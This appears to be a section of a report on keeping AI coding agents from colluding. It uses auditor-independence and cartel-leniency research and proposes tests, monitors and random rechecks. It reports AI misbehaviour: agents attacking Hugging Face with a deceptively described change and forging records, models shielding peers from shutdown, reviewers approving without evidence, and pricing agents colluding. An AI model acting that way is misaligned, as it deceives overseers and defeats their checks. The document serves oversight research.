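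The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no specific sign that it had lied, but could not rule this out. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

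## What human auditing and cartel enforcement show

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on OpenAI for transcripts and on one of the attacking models for much of the analysis. Human auditors often face a similar conflict of interest, because the firms they audit usually choose and pay them. Researchers have measured how this affects auditors' reports and tested ways to make the reports more honest. Other researchers have studied what makes partners in an illegal scheme turn each other in.

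### Auditors chosen by the polluters

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) checked auditors' pollution reports by sending staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of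 readings as within the limit.

Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. But the regulator couldn't work out which plants were breaking the law just from knowing that many reports were false.

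The researchers then worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose. | The researchers assigned auditors at random. |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated. | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees. |
| Repeat checks | Auditors expected none. | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced. |
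| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But auditors under the new arrangement still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firms reported more violations at plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. The firms' honesty depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check their work. As in the peer-preservation experiments, a checker's accuracy in one setting was a poor predictor of its accuracy in another.

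### Honest reports needed someone to act on them

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of this difference, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings.

The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when the plant was more than ten times over. Accurate reports gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was likely to punish them. The complaints in the mathematics study,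 by contrast, changed little because nobody was reading them.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each change would have been weak alone. Auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. Repeat checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor might still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover their cost. In Tirole's model of supervision, the combination would make it more expensive to bribe an auditor to stay silent.

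Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The plants probably had not suddenly become dirtier, so their auditors had probably become more honest. However, the bonus started for all of these plants at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

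The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors. The colleges never audited plants of this kind, which gave them less reason to please the plants, but they could still have developed relationships with the auditors over time.

India has since adopted part of this approach nationally. The Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors to projects. But they leave fees to separate guidelines, and they list audits assigned by the project's own developer among auditors' duties. If developers can still choose or pay their auditors in some cases, part of the old conflict of interest will remain.

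### When the checker gets to know the checked

Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The rule didn't prevent false reporting, since a plant that had to change auditors could hire another lenient one. An auditor who wants repeat business also has a reason to be lenient from the first visit.

Long relationships can also weaken checking when no money or favours are involved. The accounting profession's ethics code calls this a familiarity threat, the risk that a long or close relationship makes an accountant too sympathetic to a client or too ready to accept its work. After A's thirty clean changes, B is similarly at risk of accepting A's work too readily.

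Langfred (2004), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, found a similar pattern in self-managing teams of business students. Members of high-trust teams monitored each other less, which hurt performance when they also had a lot of freedom to work on their own. This is probably because people who work separately have to check deliberately for many of the mistakes they would notice without trying if they worked side by side.

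A and B write separate changes, so they are closer to the second kind of team. Their situation may be worse, because the students had a direct stake in their team's results, while the double charges fall on customers. But Langfred's study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat experiment, because Langfred observed how trust, freedom and performance varied together and did not assign trust or freedom at random.

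### What rotation gains and loses

An obvious remedy for familiarity is to replace the checker regularly. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, argued for mandatory auditor rotation when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

The evidence on long relationships in financial auditing is mixed. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality reports in the first two or three years of an audit firm's work for a client than in the following years, and no decline after nine years or more. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) looked at the individual partner in charge of each audit and found that partners who had served a client for a long time were less likely to warn that the company might fail.

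These findings may be compatible. An audit firm's files and staff preserve what it has learned about a client, while a new partner can still bring a fresh view. However, both studies compare relationships of different lengths, most of which were not set by a rotation rule. A company might keep an auditor for years because the auditor is lenient, or because the company's accounts are simple and cause no disputes. The results therefore don't establish exactly what forced rotation would do.

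Replacing a checker loses more knowledge in some jobs than in others. A new auditor can measure the particles in a chimney without knowing the plant's history. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year in such cases. Reviewing billing software is more like financial auditing. A newcomer in B's place might not know that a harmless-looking change to a date once caused customers to pay twice.

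*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends rotation for AI agents as well. It compares this to the way regulators rotate their staff to prevent "cognitive capture", in which officials gradually adopt the outlook of the industry they regulate. The overseer could change the agents' partners, their model versions or the models that monitor them.

Swapping AI agents is much faster than retraining people, since a new agent can read its predecessor's notes in seconds. But those notes may also pass on the habit that rotation was supposed to break. In Alice and Bob's game, rewarded newcomers often picked up such a habit from an experienced partner. A newcomer that is another copy of the same model would also have the same blind spots.

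### Giving conspirators a reason to confess

Unlike rotation, which is meant to prevent a relationship from forming, leniency programmes are meant to break up an existing conspiracy by offering immunity or a lower penalty to a cartel member who reports it. In a 2016 European case, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel. The other members were fined a total of €2.93 billion.

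*Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2015) tested how such programmes work in a laboratory game with 256 students in Rome. The students played in pairs as competing sellers, and each chose a price from 0 to 12. Each seller earned 100 points per round if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. If one charged 7 while the other charged 9, the cheaper seller earned 296 and the other earned 20. After each round, the pair had an 85% chance of playing another together.

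Before choosing prices, a pair of sellers could discuss them, but in most versions of the game this counted as an illegal cartel. Either seller could then report it, first in secret and later with knowledge of the other's price. The authority could also discover the cartel by chance. Without leniency, both sellers paid the full fine even if one had reported. With leniency, a seller who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported at the same time, each paid half the fine.

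Under the leniency rule, a seller loses much more by trusting a partner who cheats. The table applies the researchers' reasoning to a pair that has agreed on a price of 9, with a fine of 1,000 and no chance that the authority discovers the cartel on its own. It assumes that a cheater charges 7, that both sellers return permanently to the competitive price after any cheating, and that under leniency a cheater also reports the cartel.

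| A seller's choice | Partner keeps the agreement | Partner cheats, no leniency | Partner cheats, leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 1,200 | 587 | −413 |
| Cheat | 863 | 738 | 238 |

*Expected total points from this round onwards.*

If the partner keeps the agreement, a seller gains 337 points by keeping it too. If the partner cheats, a seller who kept the agreement is 151 points worse off than one who also cheated, or 651 points worse off under leniency. Let p be the chance that the partner keeps the agreement, and L the loss from keeping it when the partner cheats. Keeping it is worthwhile when

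337p ≥ (1 − p)L, which simplifies to p ≥ L/(337 + L).

p has to be at least 31% without leniency and at least 66% with it. The required level of trust also depends on the fine, and would be only 43% under leniency if the fine were 200. Leniency works here only by making sellers less willing to rely on each other. Two sellers who were certain of each other would gain just as much from colluding with leniency as without it, because neither would report and nobody else could catch them.

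### What the students did

The results mostly supported this reasoning. When the fine was 1,000 and the authority had no chance of discovering a cartel itself, the rate of attempts to form one was nearly 50 percentage points lower with leniency than in a game with no law against cartels, and 26 points lower than with the same fine but no leniency. All 20 sellers who undercut their partner in the leniency version also secretly reported the cartel.

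Fear of the authority mattered less once partners could betray each other. Raising the chance of discovery from zero to 2% reduced attempts by 16 points without leniency. With leniency, it reduced them by only about 3 points, and that smaller drop could have been due to chance.

Fear of betrayal can't explain everything, because the fine reduced attempts to collude even without leniency, when sellers had little reason to report and the authority never discovered a cartel. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the fine may have had a symbolic effect. The instructions called price discussions illegal only in the versions with a fine. Judging by the number of students, each of the eight versions was probably run only once, with 32 people, so one group's habits could have affected the comparisons, although the analysis tried to allow for this.

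Prices were sometimes higher even when fewer cartels formed. In the version with leniency and no chance of discovery, sellers who had discussed prices charged 7.93 on average, compared with 4.87 where cartels were legal. The average price across all pairs was also higher, at 4.70 compared with 4.27, though it was below 4 in the two versions that combined leniency with some chance of discovery. Prices may have been higher under leniency alone because only the pairs most confident in each other took the risk of discussing prices, and they then kept to their agreements. An overseer who relied entirely on agents to report each other might similarly catch the weakest arrangements and miss the most stable ones.

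A reporting system without leniency can help a cartel. When the fine was 200, about 20% of sellers whose partner had cheated them reported the cartel, even though they also had to pay the fine. They seem to have used the law to punish the cheater. The threat of being reported can make collusion more stable, much as price wars do in Green and Porter's model.

### What carries over to AI agents

Repeat checks should be easier on AI agents than on factories. An engineer can rerun the tests on an old billing change without travelling, and the code will not have changed since B approved it, whereas a plant's pollution varies from day to day. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing some cases at random as well as investigating suspicious ones, because agents may behave well only when they can predict a check. They also advise against letting the team that trains agents to perform well decide what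 counts as evidence of collusion. They propose these measures by analogy and do not test them.

Leniency is harder to transfer to AI agents. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the first agent to report a collusive arrangement could keep its reward while its partners lose theirs, with less protection for later reports. They describe a similar rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing programs. The rule guarantees compensation to the first seller to undercut a cartel if the others lower their prices to punish it. If all the sellers expect this, they should abandon the cartel immediately, and nobody would need to pay the compensation.

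Offering immunity for confessing works only if agents know that they are colluding and respond to incentives. Agents that have drifted into approving each other's work may see nothing to confess. But they may still admit what they did when asked, as agents in Alice and Bob's game did, so asking them may achieve more than offering immunity.

Rewards for reporting can also create new kinds of cheating. An agent might accuse an honest rival, or two agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward. A human informant can hand over emails or contracts, but an AI agent's account may be difficult to verify. Limits on communication can also make it harder for agents to report.

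Penalties and reputations also depend on the offender still being around later. A developer can very easily copy an agent, reset its memory or slightly alter its model. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who replaces a penalised "Model A" with a "Model A.1" that differs by 1% and starts with a clean record. It is unclear how much a model has to change before it counts as a different agent. Thirty clean changes by one version of A are also weaker evidence about the next version than about that one.

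Responsibility is hard to assign for a different reason. Investigators of a human cartel can often trace a decision to particular managers. The billing log shows which agent approved a faulty change, but not which part of its training or instructions led it to stop running tests. Without knowing that, the engineer might replace B with an agent that does the same. Idowu and colleagues add that sanctions could unfairly punish a company for behaviour that emerged between agents without anyone programming it.

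The hardest problem may be separating collusion from useful cooperation, and neither experiment had to solve it. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the colleges could measure the pollutants again. In the laboratory, the researchers defined any discussion of prices as a cartel. That definition would be far too broad for A and B. A rule that every approval must include a fresh test run would be closer to the Gujarat limits, because someone other than A or B could check whether they had followed it.

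## How to allow trust on a task while keeping checks independent

A rule requiring a fresh test run gives the engineer something to verify, but A and B still have to insist on the run when skipping it would be easier. Designers can train agents to insist, take the choice away from them, or give the checking to someone else. Most teams will need several of these measures.

### Scoring a verdict by its evidence

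In Alice and Bob's game, agents learned from feedback to accept work without the complete log the rule required. Luo and colleagues trained agents out of this habit with PROVE, a method that scores each verdict by the evidence behind it.

| What reached the agent | Score for accepting | Score for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, and the work was correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, and the work was faulty | −1 | +1 |
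| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

An agent without the log always scores higher by rejecting the work than by accepting it, however reliable its partner is. These scores can stay the same as the agents improve, whereas a penalty for accepting faulty work would have to grow. Rejecting everything isn't the best policy, because an agent can earn a point only by getting the log and judging the work correctly.

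The agents never see these scores, and they read the same feedback during training as before. PROVE changes only which of their actions training makes more likely.

A training run contains hundreds of model calls but only a dozen verdicts. If the whole run got one score, training would also reinforce the bad acceptances in a run that went well overall. PROVE therefore scores each call by the result it affects. A message gets the average score of both agents' verdicts, and a private reflection gets the score of the agent's next verdict. Calls an agent makes while solving its own task score +1 if its answer is correct and −1 otherwise. PROVE then compares each call with the same call in other runs of the same tasks.

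Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each, long enough for the habit to form. They tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes each.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log, when it was too long to send | 65% | 1% |
| Verdicts accepting without the log, when it was too long to send | 72.5% | 5.5% |
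| Verdicts accepting without the log, when agents could send it | 47.5% | 33% |
| Verdicts accepting the work once the complete log had arrived | 92% | 92.3% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87% | 86.5% |

The agents did not learn to reject everything, and they remained about as good at their own tasks. Scoring the task-solving calls seems to have preserved that ability. After four rounds of training, agents solved 86.7% of their tasks with PROVE and 80.8% in a version without those scores.

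Training also worked when only one agent received it. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without consulting the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The partner did so in 69%, about as often as before. An overseer could therefore benefit from training only the reviewing agent.

The trained agents received more misleading feedback than the untrained agents because they rejected more often. Over the ten sequences, they were told 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. They still sometimes wrote reflections that loosened the rule, but they accepted without the log in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72%.

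The result is weakest in the situation most like A and B's. When agents could send the log, trained agents still accepted without it in a third of verdicts, or 21% under a looser check of whether the log arrived. The training also covers only one game, although it still worked when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

PROVE also needs a program that can confirm the evidence arrived, and agents must not be able to forge that evidence. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to make false entries in their own records. Luo and colleagues suggest using test results with a digital signature, or logs that nobody can edit.

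### Rules that agents can follow

Even perfectly trained agents would have served their overseer badly in the restricted version of the game, because the rule made them reject good work along with bad. A better rule requires evidence that agents can send through the channel, and allows an agent to answer "unable to verify" without losing credit.

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass each other forms with fixed fields. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. The booking agent guesses the departure airport and seat class wrong when the request is ordinary text, but asks for them when the request is a form with those two fields empty. An approval form for A and B could have a field for the test record, and the software could reject the form if that field is empty.

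An agent can still put something worthless in the field, much as Claude Sonnet created an empty file for a list that did not exist, so the system that runs the tests should fill in the field. Two agents can also read the same field differently. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March and a supplier who reads the same form as 18 crates for 3 July. "Tests passed" therefore needs an exact definition, including which tests and on which version of the code.

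Untrained agents often failed to send the complete log even when they could, so making the rule possible to follow isn't enough.

### Separate jobs, memories and channels

Unlike B, a separate monitor would have no work of its own waiting for A's approval, so A would have less to offer it. It should also get its evidence directly from the test system, since A could leave something out.

Separate memory matters because a pair of agents can carry a bad habit forward through their shared history, as happened in Cahyono's experiments. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how much shared history agents accumulate. For group decisions, they also suggest hiding the other agents' answers until each has given its own. B and the monitor could likewise each give a verdict before seeing the other's.

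Reid and colleagues also advise developers to keep a monitor's scores out of the rewards used to train the agents it watches. Otherwise the agents may learn to satisfy the monitor without improving their work.

The main drawback is lost knowledge, as when a company changes auditors. People could give the monitor a short list of confirmed faults instead of the agents' conversations. This would preserve what was learned about the faults without exposing the monitor to A's account of them.

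Separation doesn't guarantee an honest or accurate verdict. The monitor might still protect A from shutdown, as models did in the peer-preservation experiments, or, if the monitor is a copy of A, it might miss what A missed.

### What mixing models can prevent

There is only weak evidence that using different models makes it harder for agents to reach an understanding, though the models could have different blind spots. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested which differences between pricing agents weaken collusion. Most of its agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

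| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cared only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one of which could not see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler program that learns by trial and error | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning |
| Two patient agents, one on a model less than half the size | 21% |
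| Three, four or five patient agents | 36%, 11% or 3% |

Differences in the agents' goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The mixed-size pair took longer to settle, an average of 458 rounds compared with 195, and then charged almost as much. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, and only adding more sellers after that helped.

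Mixing models from different companies did not help much either. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of firms run by models decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by each specialising in a different product. On a scale from 0 to 4, collusion averaged 3.2 for pairs using models from different companies and 3.0 for pairs using the same model.

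Using a mix of models may still help because they have different blind spots, though leading models share many errors. Reid and colleagues recommend diversity for that reason, but they note that the AI Village group already included models from several companies when it spent four days looking for the invented list.

The result about hidden prices may be more useful for A and B. A can repay a lenient reviewer only if it knows who approved its change, so in a larger team the engineer could assign reviewers at random and hide their names. This idea is an analogy from pricing, and no experiment here tested it on code review. Hiding names would also make it harder for an author to ask the reviewer a question.

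### Penalties that don't depend on a prompt

An overseer can also tell agents not to collude. Studies disagree about how well this works, even for the same model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, patient GPT-5 Mini agents charged 57% above the competitive price, but 29% below it when told to avoid collusion. However, when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a written ban on collusion, its average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The studies used different games and wording, and had only 5 and 15 runs per condition, respectively. A prompt that works in one setting therefore needs to be retested in another.

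Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the ban with penalties that a separate program enforced. The program checked the firms' public figures for signs that they were dividing the market. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, or suspend it. A public document set out every possible step in advance, including how a firm could return to good standing, and the program recorded each action in an append-only log.

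Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rule, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforced penalties. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so the existence of penalties was not enough to make the agents behave well.

The theory behind the design is that a penalty deters collusion if

pS ≥ G,

where p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty and G is what colluding gains in each round. If A gains 2 points a round from colluding and has a one in five chance of a penalty, the penalty has to cost it at least 10 points.

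The result probably overstates how much collusion fell. The collusion score used the same kinds of measures that triggered the fines, so agents could improve it by staying below the program's thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds. The firms' total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines may explain part of that. The agents also received a notice about their status every round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

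A and B's rule is easier to enforce than a ban on dividing a market, because the system that stores the code can refuse any change without a fresh test record. Penalties are needed only for things software can't block, such as approving changes after tests that are too weak. The engineer could respond by suspending an agent's right to approve changes. In the market experiment, some penalties expired after a set time. That would be a mistake here, because waiting doesn't show that an agent has become more reliable.

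### One agent responsible for the whole result

Tests of separate changes can all pass while the complete system fails. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, teams often missed such failures because each coder treated the whole program as someone else's job. The most effective remedy was to make one of the eight coders the safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write the safety requirements before dividing the work.

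On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over an ordinary team, averaged across five Claude models. The lead alone added 26 points and the document alone 15. A single agent did 24 points better than an ordinary team, so a team with the combination also did better than a single agent.

The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. More testing, finding and fixing of problems statistically accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document probably made coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not work reliably, nor did telling coders to pass concerns to the manager.

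The benefits were smaller for the news recommender. The combination cut misinformation by 8.5 points, the document by about 5, and the lead alone by an amount that could be due to chance. A single agent still did better than any of these teams, and beat an ordinary team by about 12 points. In both tasks, improving safety also reduced performance on the business goal.

A safety lead's job is to make sure that someone tests the whole system, but the lead isn't an independent monitor, so someone else has to check the lead. If A were the lead, it would be judging a system it had largely written, and B would still depend on A's approval.

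### What the Australian report adds

The experiments provide little information about the people at the end of the chain. Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government discusses them much more. It bases its controls on research and industry practice but does not test them together.

| Control in the report | How the engineer could use it | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each reviewer's workload | Slow the agents down when too many changes are waiting | Delays during busy weeks |
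| Sort decisions by risk | Personally approve changes to what customers pay, and leave minor ones to automatic rules | Someone may misjudge the risk |
| Plant known errors | Add faulty changes to the queue and count how many people catch | The faults must never reach customers |
| Record the full chain of work | Log each agent's actions and handoffs | Too much to read without search tools |
| Give each agent copy its own identity and a named human owner | Trace an approval to one copy of B and to the person answerable for it | Doesn't show whether the approval was right |
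| Let reviewers stop work and undo it | Pause A, or restore last week's billing code | Can't undo everything, such as an email to a customer |

Planting errors is especially useful because it measures how well the checking works. An engineer who finds no errors in a month may have excellent agents or may have stopped looking. If they also missed eight of ten planted errors, they have probably stopped looking.

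Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each approval and how often they overrule one. They propose this for people, but it would work for B too. A record showing that B approved everything within seconds would have revealed the problem before the end of the month.

The report recommends adding an AI check that verifies the final output against the original task. This is sensible when the check runs real tests, but the experiments give less reason for optimism than the report suggests. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, AI reviewers told to look for system-wide safety problems did not reliably improve the results. Giving a reviewer the evidence and the authority to act probably matters more than just adding one.

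### A design for two coding agents and a monitor

Suppose A's change has just charged some customers twice. The engineer restores the old code and treats A as a newcomer. The team now also has a monitor, M, which runs on another company's model. M has no access to A and B's conversations, needs nothing from either of them and reports only to the engineer.

B can still rely on A's notes and build on code that has passed its checks. But no change goes live without a fresh test run, which the test system starts and records itself. If the tests can't run, B marks the change "unable to verify" and leaves it for the engineer. M examines every change along with its requirements and test record, and gives a verdict before seeing B's. B also tests the complete billing system each night.

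Until the engineer trusts A again, B reads all of A's changes line by line, and the engineer approves any that affect what customers pay. Only checked work can end this period. Suppose the engineer has no idea how reliable A is now, and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If people then check n of A's changes and find s of them sound, the chance that the next one is sound is

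(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This estimate is one half before any checks, and 11/12, or about 92%, after ten checked successes. If B then approves twenty more changes that nobody checks, the estimate stays at 11/12. Counting those approvals as successes would raise it to 31/32, or about 97%, with no new evidence.

The count restarts after the failure because the cause may be new. If the engineer counted the double charge as one failure after thirty successes, the estimate would still be 31/33, or 94%. The count should also restart when a developer updates A's model.

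An estimate of 11/12 still means about one change in twelve could be faulty. Reaching 99% would take 98 checked successes in a row. Ten successes are enough for B to stop rereading A's routine code, but not enough to justify dropping the tests.

The successes have to come from checks that A can't predict. The team makes 200 changes a week, and people recheck 10 or 20 of them, chosen at random after B and M have given their verdicts. About half will be A's, so A needs about two weeks to collect ten checked successes at 10 rechecks a week, or one week at 20. M's approvals don't count towards the ten, because M may share A's blind spots.

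Random rechecks also test B and M. If a share f of the changes they approve is faulty, the chance that n rechecks include at least one faulty change is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 10% of the items are faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault is about 65% with 10 rechecks and 88% with 20. These figures assume that people notice every fault they recheck. If they notice only half, the chances fall to 40% and 64%. The engineer can use planted errors to find out which figures are more accurate.

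Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If only 1% of changes are faulty, 20 rechecks have an 18% chance of including one. The rechecks would probably expose a habit of careless approval within a few weeks, but could easily miss the fault on 29 February. To catch faults like that, the team needs better tests, and A shouldn't be the only one writing them.

Only the engineer can declare that A is trusted again. A, B and M can each ask for this, but A and B would benefit from lighter checking, and M has no responsibility to the customers. Before deciding, the engineer should know what caused the double charge and how the rechecks went. In a larger company, the decision could go to someone whose deadlines don't depend on A, for the same reason that Gujarat's factories should not choose their auditors.

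The log records, for each change:

- which copy and version of each agent wrote, approved and monitored it
- the test record, and how long B and M each spent on the change
- both verdicts and the reasons for them
- the result of any recheck by a person.

The log also records every change in an agent's standing, who made it, and the evidence for it. Agents can read their own standing but can't edit the log.

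Restored trust relaxes only two checks. B no longer has to read A's routine changes line by line, and the engineer no longer has to approve each of A's changes to what customers pay. The tests, M's reviews and the random rechecks continue as before. If A and B become too trusting again, B may miss some faults, but that won't stop the other checks.

### Whether the checking costs more than teamwork saves

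Too much checking can ruin a team, as it did in Chen's escape game. A design with tests, a monitor and human rechecks could seem to repeat that mistake.

How much time the team saves depends on which checks trust removes. Suppose B needs ten minutes to read one of A's changes carefully, and a test run takes two. For A's 100 changes a week, reading and testing take 20 hours. Once the engineer trusts A again, B only has to wait for the tests, which take a little over three hours. If a human recheck takes 15 minutes, 10 rechecks a week take two and a half hours and 20 take five hours, while rechecking all 200 changes would take 50 hours. M's reviews add computing costs but can run while A and B work on something else. The team keeps most of the time that trust saves because the remaining checks are either automatic or cover only a sample.

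The objection is stronger when no easy test exists. Luo and colleagues say their method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. If A proposes a new design for the whole billing system, M might have to do nearly as much work as A to give an independent opinion, and people might have to do the same to check M. The engineer could keep such decisions for people, or give the work to one agent and use the resources saved to check it.
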